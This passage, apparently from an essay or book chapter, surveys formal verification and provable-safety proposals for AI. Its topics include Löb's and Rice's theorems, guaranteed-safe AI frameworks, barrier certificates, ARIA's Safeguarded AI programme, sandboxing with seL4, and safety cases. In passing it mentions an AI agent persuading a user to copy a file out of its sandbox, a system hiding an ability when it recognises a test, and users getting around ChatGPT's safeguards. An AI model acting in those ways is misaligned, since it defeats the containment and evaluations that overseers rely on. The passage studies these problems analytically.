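In practice, designers can also avoid the obstacle by changing what the agent has to prove. They can allow any successor that contains the same proof checker and acts only with its approval. The agent can prove this from the successor's code, without proving that everything the checker accepts is true. People rely on ordinary mathematics in much the same way, without a proof that it is consistent. The drawbacks are that the successor can never switch to a better proof system and that the designers have to fix the approval rule in advance. These drawbacks seem acceptable for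 a limited system, but the approach doesn't explain how an agent could work out for itself which changes to its own reasoning are safe.

The research did lead to a use for Löb's theorem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Let S be the statement that both cooperate. If S has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so □S → S is provable. By Löb's theorem, S is provable too, so the programs cooperate. Later work extended this result to programs with limited time and memory.

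### Programs that no checker can settle

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs. In 1953 Henry Rice published a theorem that limits what a program can determine about other programs. If a property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, then no checker can correctly determine for every program, from its code, whether it has the property.

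No checker can correctly determine for every program whether it ever opens the gas valve. If we had one, we could use it to determine whether any program Q finishes. We would check a new program that runs Q without access to the valve, then opens the valve. This program opens the valve if and only if Q finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it finishes.

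A verifier for all programs therefore can't be both sound and complete. If it never approves an unsafe program, it must also fail to approve some safe ones. But engineers don't need to verify every possible program, so they can write one that is easy to check and reject any that the verifier can't settle. For example, the last instruction before the valve could replace "open" with "wait" whenever the pressure is above 5 bar. A short proof then shows that the program never opens the valve above that pressure, provided the rest of the code can't bypass or change this instruction. The proof holds even if nobody understands the rest of the code or knows whether it finishes.

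Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a fixed network with finitely many possible inputs, because a computer could try them all. But if each of an aircraft network's five inputs is a 32-bit number, there are 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, and checking them at a billion per second would take more than 10³¹ years. The verifiers for those networks avoid this by handling whole ranges of inputs at once, although the general verification problem is NP-complete.

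An AI agent that repeatedly runs a network, writes notes and reads them back is more like a general computer. With unlimited memory, it can carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies. A real computer has limited memory, which makes the agent's safety decidable in principle, but one gigabyte has about 2^(8.6 billion) possible states, too many to check one by one. Limiting the number of steps also makes safety decidable, though deciding it may still take a lot of computation.

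### An argument from Kolmogorov complexity

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues that verification has a limit even for single decisions. Many different programs can print a given string x, and the size of the smallest one is called the string's *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x). A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A million random coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because short programs are too few to produce more than a tiny share of all strings of that length.

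Hasan encodes an input, the AI system's output and a safety policy as one string x. The statement P(x) is true if the output satisfies the policy. He assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least some fixed fraction of the strings of that length, such as one in a thousand, satisfy the policy. Some of these strings must have very high complexity, because there aren't enough short programs to generate them all.

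His theorem is that a sound proof system can't prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" once n is large enough. Suppose it could. A program could then search all possible proofs until it found one of such a statement, and print x. Most of this program is the same for every n, so its length grows only with the number of digits in n. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program takes about 10,020 bits. It would print a string that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

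Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all policy-compliant decisions above any given level of complexity. This doesn't follow, because the theorem rules out proving P(x) and K(x) > n together, and a safety verifier only needs to prove P(x). Suppose each record contains a camera picture, the distance to the car in front and the command "brake" or "continue". The policy requires "brake" whenever the distance is below 30 metres. A verifier only has to compare a number with 30 and read one word, so it can certify every compliant record, however complex the picture is. The same is true of any policy that a program can check for a single decision.

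Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each decision. This can save a verifier a lot of searching, but it can't extend what the proof system can prove. If the attached proof is valid, the original verifier could have found it by going through all proofs in turn. We can therefore conclude little from Hasan's result about whether a real system can be verified. Real limits of this kind appear when the specification covers everything a program might ever do, as in Rice's theorem.

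### How much people and AI would have to communicate

Two papers for the AAAI conference in January 2026, both by the same researcher, take another approach to the limits of safety. The first is about how much information people and AI systems must exchange to agree on what matters. In its model, N agents, human or artificial, start with different beliefs about M objectives. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until they almost certainly agree on every objective to within ε. The agents reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power, so agreement should be at least as hard for real people and machines.

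The main result is that, in the worst case, the number of bits they have to exchange grows at least in proportion to

M · N² · log(1/ε).

The author takes this to mean that aligning an AI system with all human values is intractable. The formula gives huge numbers when there are enormously many objectives or agents. With a million agents, N² alone is a trillion. But with 1,000 objectives, three agents and a margin of one in a thousand, it gives only about 90,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes, ignoring the constant factor.

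A second bound, which makes further assumptions about how the agents communicate, is much more demanding. The number of bits grows in proportion to M · N² · D, where D is the number of states of the world that might matter. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe the world, D is about 10³⁰. For agents with limited computing power that learn from samples, the resources needed can even grow exponentially with D if rare events matter. The paper concludes that a reward function can't be safe from exploitation in every situation, and that developers should concentrate on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

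These bounds describe the worst case, in which agreement about some situations may not be evidence of agreement about others. Human values probably have more structure, since a rule such as "don't release toxic gas" covers a huge number of situations. Nobody has measured how much this structure reduces the communication needed. The bounds are good evidence against a method claimed to work for any values, but weak evidence that people can't convey the values they actually have.

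One critic pointed out that a language model might learn most of what it needs to know about human values from its training text, and people would then only have to indicate which part of that knowledge it should follow. The author replied that the model would still need the same information, whether it came from training or later instruction. The critic accepted this but noted that some bits are much easier to supply than others, since 30 trillion tokens of training text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store.

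The second paper proposes a smaller target that people might agree on more easily. The AI system would, in order of priority, defer to people, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. No gain in a lower priority could make up for a loss in a higher one. The paper proves that, in a mathematical model of the off-switch problem, the best policy for such a system keeps it under human control. The result also covers successors the system creates.

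A reader objected that strict priorities may leave the lower ones with no influence. If one action scores 0.9999999 on the first priority and another scores 0.9999998, the system has to choose the first action, however the two compare on the others. Estimates of long-term consequences will almost always differ by at least this much. The author answered that the safety priorities test only the next step, and that a system can satisfy the first priority exactly by waiting for approval. The reader accepted that this works in the model, but pointed out that someone still has to build a real AI system that judges its safety priorities one step at a time.

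## Proposals for AI with quantitative safety guarantees

Engineers who build an aircraft or a nuclear plant have to show that the chance of a serious accident is acceptably low. Several researchers want the same for powerful AI systems. Their proposals require a mathematical description of the world around the system, an exact definition of harm, and a proof that the system's actions keep the chance of harm below a limit. They don't require anyone to explain how the AI system works.

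### Programs that carry their own proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose extending *proof-carrying code* to machines. In this approach, from George Necula's 1998 thesis, a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Under the proposal, a graphics chip would not run code without a valid proof, and a DNA synthesiser would not make a sequence without one. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. The design program, the data centre, the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plan could fail at any of these points.

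The scheme relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding a proof may take a very capable AI system that people have no reason to trust, but a simple program can check it. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, can be written in 300 lines of Python. A correct checker rejects a faulty proof, however intelligent the system that wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker, and they want people to keep control of the specification.

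They expect that most of the programs that eventually run will not be neural networks, whose internal workings seem too messy to verify. They see learning as the strength of networks, and think that once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as well. Language models could write that code, or interpretability tools could extract it from the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described what he called a toy example, in which an automated method turned a network that had learned to add into Python code. His group then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Extracting the algorithm from a large language model would be far harder, since researchers can't yet fully explain even much smaller networks.

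Tegmark and Omohundro also claim this is the only path to controllable AI. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a hostile AI might find. This is correct for a computer considered in isolation, but the proof may be too long for anyone to write down, so failing to find one doesn't show the property is false. The argument also covers only the computer, but the virus does its harm outside it.

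### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The following year, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a more general framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett, who helped develop the Reluplex verifier for the aircraft networks. A *guaranteed safe* AI system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions, including how uncertain that response is.
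- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, in terms of the quantities in the world model.
- A *verifier* produces a certificate that anyone can check. It shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't.

Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs depend on inputs. The proofs about the aircraft networks covered only that relationship, so they didn't show that the aircraft stay apart.

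Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table gives examples.

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Models proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Specification | Judges' intuitions about whether behaviour is safe | Hand-written rules for a few properties | A full statement of everything people might want |
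| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated attacks that use the system's internal states | A proved limit on the failure probability, short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers on eleven levels, of which only the top three count as strong guarantees. Ordinary safety testing falls near the bottom. The paper cites the example of ChatGPT, which was evaluated for months before release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

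The AI that chooses the actions can be a trained network whose workings are unexplained. The verifier checks the network or its proposed actions against the world model and the specification, so it doesn't matter how the network chose them. The proof that checkers is a draw similarly used a game program's estimates to guide the search, but its correctness didn't depend on them. A trained network inside the world model or the specification is riskier, because an error there could lead the verifier to approve a harmful action.

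Dalrymple and colleagues also give a reason to expect that the world will often be easier to explain than the AI. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can write a comparably short and understandable description of how to play well. They leave open whether this holds in other areas. It is much less clear for a household robot, whose world includes people.

### A certificate for a small reactor

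A certificate can cover an unlimited number of future steps without listing them. Suppose a trained network controls a reactor that explodes at 100 degrees. Each minute, the temperature in the world model rises by one degree with probability 1/11 and otherwise falls by one degree. For simplicity, the temperature has no lower limit. The temperature T is now 98 degrees.

Define

B = 10^(T − 100).

B is never negative. It starts at 10^(−2), or 0.01, and it is at least 1 whenever the reactor is at 100 degrees or more. After one minute, B has either grown tenfold or shrunk to a tenth, so its expected value is

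(1/11) · 10B + (10/11) · B/10 = B.

On average, therefore, B never rises.

These facts limit the chance of an explosion. Suppose the reactor runs for n minutes or until it explodes, whichever comes first. The expected value of B at the end is at most 0.01, because no step raises it. Let p be the probability that the reactor has exploded. B is at least 1 if it has exploded and at least 0 otherwise, so the expected value of B is at least p. Therefore p is at most 0.01. This limit doesn't depend on n, so the chance of an explosion is at most 1 percent even if the reactor runs forever.

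The same argument works for any function with these properties, called a *barrier certificate*. Another trained network could generate B, since the verifier only needs to check that B is non-negative, low enough at the start and at least 1 in every unsafe state, and that it does not increase on average at any step. The last check takes one line of algebra in this example. For a real controller, it must cover every state the system could reach, which requires methods like those used for the aircraft networks.

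### When the world model is slightly wrong

Now suppose the model leaves out a fault that makes the reactor explode immediately, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each minute. The fault raises B to 1, which adds at most 0.0001 to its expected value per minute. After n minutes, the limit on the chance of an explosion is

0.01 + 0.0001 · n.

After 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, the bound is 0.11. After 10,000 minutes, or about a week, it is 1.01, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The loose bound reflects a real danger, since the true chance of an explosion in this example is about 10 percent after 1,000 minutes and 64 percent after 10,000.

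Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation in a footnote. If a plan provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, then the plan meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is 90 percent after 1,000 steps and 37 percent after 10,000.

The verifier can't determine ε, because ε describes the difference between the model and the world. To keep the added risk below 1 percent over a year of one-minute steps, ε must be below about 2 in 100 million. By the 3/n rule, showing this with observations alone would take about 300 years without an error. Most of the confidence therefore has to come from other sources, such as well-tested physics or redundant parts whose failure rates engineers already know.

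Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two precautions. The system can watch for signs that the model is wrong and hand control to a simple, trustworthy backup when it finds them. A self-driving car needs such a backup because it can't switch itself off on a motorway. Developers can also verify the system for a limited period and stop it when the period ends unless a new verification succeeds. This makes the proofs easier, but the risks of successive periods add up. If the limit is 2 percent per day, an accident could become likely within a couple of months. Repeating the verification therefore helps only if people use the new observations to correct the model.

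### Modelling the physical world

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. He compares the proposals with the verification of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a tool called PropCheck to show that faults in the software itself would not cause a failure. The proof didn't cover a defective transistor or the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. If so, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

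Dickson draws the same conclusion from self-driving cars. Companies have invested heavily in them and use formal verification for parts of the software, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. He thinks formal models can give useful estimates of failure rates, but not guarantees. Part of this disagreement is over what counts as a guarantee, because a certificate like the one for the reactor allows some chance of failure. The main question is whether anyone can prove a limit on that chance for the real reactor.

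Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is an advantage over unstated assumptions. But a developer who has a certificate still needs to test the real system, because testing and modelling fail in different ways. A test on a real reactor includes the effects of every fault the reactor has, even those nobody has thought of, while a proof includes only the faults in the model.

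They also argue that if an AI system is capable enough to carry out a complicated, dangerous plan, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a planner can choose a plan whose results are easy to predict and model only those results accurately, while a safety proof needs a model that covers everything that could go wrong. The planner's model may also exist only as parameters that nobody can interpret.

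An older objection, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that today's theories are extremely reliable under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. The harder problem is that nobody can calculate how a hospital or a city will behave from the laws of particle physics.

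People are especially hard to model. Dickson notes that Google researchers needed years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and that the mapping produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes. He concludes that nobody will soon have the data to predict human beings exactly.

Some proofs don't need such predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the world model should specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, without assigning them probabilities, and that the verifier should check all of them. For example, a car's world model could assume only that a pedestrian runs no faster than 3 metres per second. The car would then have to drive very cautiously. A pedestrian standing 2 metres from the lane could enter it within 0.67 seconds, and a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop in that time only if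 it is travelling at about 17 kilometres per hour or less. It might therefore have to slow to that speed to pass every pedestrian. A model that assumes pedestrians usually stay on the pavement allows faster driving, but then the guarantee depends on that assumption.

### Defining harm

A proof also needs an exact definition of harm. For DNA synthesis, Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus harms people requires simulating the virus and a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly says that such predictions would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

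A commenter on Dickson's post replied that the objection applies to a much more ambitious proposal than the one made. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and checking an order against a list doesn't require simulating bodies. But elsewhere in the paper, they describe an AI that uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a limit. The objection is strong against this second proposal. The first is feasible but protects only against the pathogens on the list, and an AI could help someone design a new one.

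Chatbots are even harder. Dickson asks how a model could determine whether an answer will spread misinformation, since the person who receives it might post it online, put it in a speech or send it to anyone. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it without its context, so it isn't clear what the specification should forbid.

Quinn Dougherty, a specialist in software for writing formal proofs, makes a more general version of this objection in *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof*. He had tried to solve how to align AI with human aims four or five times since 2021, for at least a couple of months each time. He concluded that the gap between the world and the specification is a bigger problem than the gap between the specification and the program, and that verification closes only the second gap. He also thinks existing specification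 languages can't express what people care about, such as whether an AI system is deceiving them.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is difficult, because a measurable substitute for harm may work well in ordinary situations but fail once a powerful system searches for ways to satisfy it. They respond that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, such as "keep the reactor below 100 degrees" rather than "make the reactor as safe as possible", so that the system gains nothing by optimizing further.

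Their most practical reply is to begin with properties that people can already define. For example, a computer should let nobody log in without valid credentials, and an AI chip should stop working outside a permitted area. These rules would prevent some serious misuse, but they would not stop an AI system from giving harmful advice to an authorised user.

### The cost of proofs and the machine in front of you

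Dougherty also expects the proposals to fail because of competition. Writing proofs is slow and expensive, so a company that insists on them will lose customers to one that doesn't, and its investors may want to dismiss the proof engineers. A regulator could punish companies for skipping proofs, but that would not help if the first failure killed everyone. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that much of the cost is incurred only once. With a good specification and a fast verifier in place, checking the next AI system should be cheap, whereas thorough testing must start again for each new model. This seems right for a stable task such as operating a power grid, but less so for general-purpose assistants, whose uses keep changing.

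Dougherty also sees a problem with proofs that nobody understands. If aliens sent a one-gigabyte file containing a purported proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and a computer accepted it, he would still treat the result only as evidence. When a reader asked what could go wrong, he named a bug in the proof checker and mistakes in translating the statement into formal language. Using a small checker that many people have inspected greatly reduces the first risk. To guard against the second, people have to read the statement and all its definitions, though not the proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, but a claim that a robot is safe in a city would include a model of the city, which could be too long for anyone to read.

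Finally, users have to know that the proof applies to the machine they are using. Dickson points out that a synthesiser might contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit, and that nobody can tell over the internet which chatbot is answering. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that governments that distrust each other could rely on certificates, but Dickson expects these to require continuous inspections that AI companies would refuse.

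Tegmark and Omohundro want tamper-proof chips that erase their secret keys when a sensor detects interference. Devices with some of these features exist, but Tegmark and Omohundro list provable tamper detection among the unsolved problems. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the bits in a neighbouring row, and a proof about the program alone would not rule this out.

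### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme to put these ideas into practice. David Dalrymple (davidad) designed and originally led it. One part was to build tools for writing world models and specifications. ARIA planned for AI assistants to help people write and review these models and specifications, and to show people examples of what a system might do. Another part was to develop the machine learning needed to use the tools.

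In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning part just before applications closed. Davidad thought he would probably not have selected any team. The last four or five frontier models had improved so quickly that he expected many of the necessary capabilities to appear soon without ARIA's help. This forecast about AI capabilities did not show that the proposed guarantees work.

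The programme then put more effort into its tools, changed leadership and issued a revised plan in May 2026. As evidence of how fast AI is improving, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 independently rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now aims to provide quantitative guarantees for code, control systems and models produced by AI. Possible uses still include power grids, supply chains and clinical trials, but the focus has narrowed to cybersecurity.

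ARIA has committed £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. Some aim to contain AI agents, and others to protect code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA has another call for proposals open and expects to fund a small number of projects from it.

The new focus avoids some of the critics' objections. People designed computers to follow exact rules, so a world model of a program's memory can be far more accurate than one of a human body. The requirement "no program can read another program's memory" is also much easier to define than harm. But the guarantee is narrower, since secure software protects people from break-ins but doesn't make the AI that uses it safe.

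Security specialists see some value in this narrower aim. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible areas of work. Proving that AI systems can't take specific dangerous actions, such as copying protected data to the outside, ranked ninth in importance. The report discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that could profit from this recommendation.

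### Verified software around a model

A trained network is usually only one part of a larger program, and much of the rest is ordinary code that engineers can verify. Commenting on Dougherty's post, a developer of self-driving software said one can prove that a module doesn't leak memory, that it always finishes on time, or that an optimised version gives the same outputs as the original. Dougherty liked his plan, which was to measure the network's performance rather than prove it, and to let a simpler, more robust program take over in some situations.

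The developer would also train a second network to succeed where the first one fails. This helps little if the same unusual inputs mislead both networks. Engineers can prove the ordinary code that switches between the networks is correct, but that wouldn't show how often both networks fail on the same input.

The best-known example of verified software is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers proved that its code behaves exactly as its specification requires, assuming that the hardware works correctly. A system like this could keep an AI agent inside a restricted part of a computer. This guarantee would hold however clever the agent is, because it depends on the operating system's code, not the agent's intentions. The guarantee would not stop the agent from persuading a user to copy a file for it.

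Such a proof also cannot easily cover effects on other systems. A program might be proven to send requests only to approved addresses, but someone else's server at one of those addresses may have an unknown bug that makes it fail after a particular series of ordinary requests. To rule this out, the world model would have to include the code of every system the program might contact.

### What AI-written proofs change

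Little software comes with a proof, mainly because proofs have taken so much labor. The seL4 proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took about 11 person-years, not counting the development of general tools. At that rate, a million lines would take more than 1,200 person-years.

Language models have greatly reduced the effort such work takes for small programs. In September 2025 a group that included Tegmark tested whether models could write both a program and its proof for each of 12,504 formal specifications. The models succeeded in 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in a system for the language Rust and 27 percent in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. On an easier task, in which the models only add proof hints to an existing program, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. A failed attempt wastes only computing time, because the checker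 rejects it.

These tasks were mostly short and already had a formal specification. A large system has thousands of parts that depend on each other, and people wrote most existing code without planning to verify it. ARIA's eight projects are meant to find out how well AI can handle such systems, so the saving there is still unknown. But for small, self-contained programs, Dougherty's objection that proofs take too long is much weaker than when he made it.

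People still have to decide what to prove, even when proofs take less work to produce. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities that more than 100 specialists discussed at a conference, separates *verification* from *validation*. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether the specification and the system meet people's needs. A proof checker can handle verification, but no formal rule defines what counts as meeting people's needs.

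A bad specification can be more dangerous when an AI writes the program. Suppose a hospital asks for a database that never shows a patient's record to anyone without permission. A program that never shows a record to anybody meets this specification, and its proof is very short. A human programmer would know that doctors need the records, but a system that searches for any program with a valid proof may return the useless one. The hospital would notice this mistake immediately, but it might take years to discover that the specification doesn't cover former employees whose permission nobody cancelled.

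Dalrymple and colleagues think AI can help here too, by suggesting specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two versions conflict. An assistant could ask whether the former employee should still have access, a question hospital staff can answer. It can't decide this for them, and it may fail to ask about the case that later turns out to matter.

### How AI companies argue for safety

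The large AI companies' published plans mostly rely on evidence and judgement rather than proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Safety cases have long been used for aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. They may contain proofs, but they can also rely on tests, expert opinion and procedures for dealing with accidents.

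One common argument for a system's safety is that it lacks the ability to cause serious harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, cites a template for applying this argument to cyberattacks. The argument needs no world model in the strict sense, because the effects of an attack hardly matter if the system can't write a working one. But the argument weakens as systems become more capable, and a system that recognises tests might hide an ability.

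Developers then have to argue that a capable system won't misuse its abilities. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison of company policies, quotes Anthropic's commitment at the time to develop an "affirmative case" that would identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic didn't express "acceptable" as a probability, and its leaders would have reviewed the case. At OpenAI, a safety advisory group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May that relates these practices to new laws in California and the European Union, but the company still manages the most serious risks under its existing Preparedness Framework.

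Companies can apply this approach to the models they have, which is a clear advantage over a certificate. Nobody has a world model that covers everything a general-purpose assistant might do, so insisting on one would rule out such systems for now. Tegmark draws that conclusion, and said in his talk *Provably Safe AI* that highly capable general AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. With the companies' approach, however, outsiders can't easily tell how much risk remains, or check the reasoning without trusting the people who did the tests.

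The two approaches can also work together. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call for safety cases with numerical guarantees, based on theory, tests or both. A safety case for the reactor could include the certificate as proof that the modelled risk is at most 1 percent. It would also need evidence that unmodelled faults are rarer than 1 in 10,000 per minute. That evidence would have to come from inspections, tests and experience with similar reactors.
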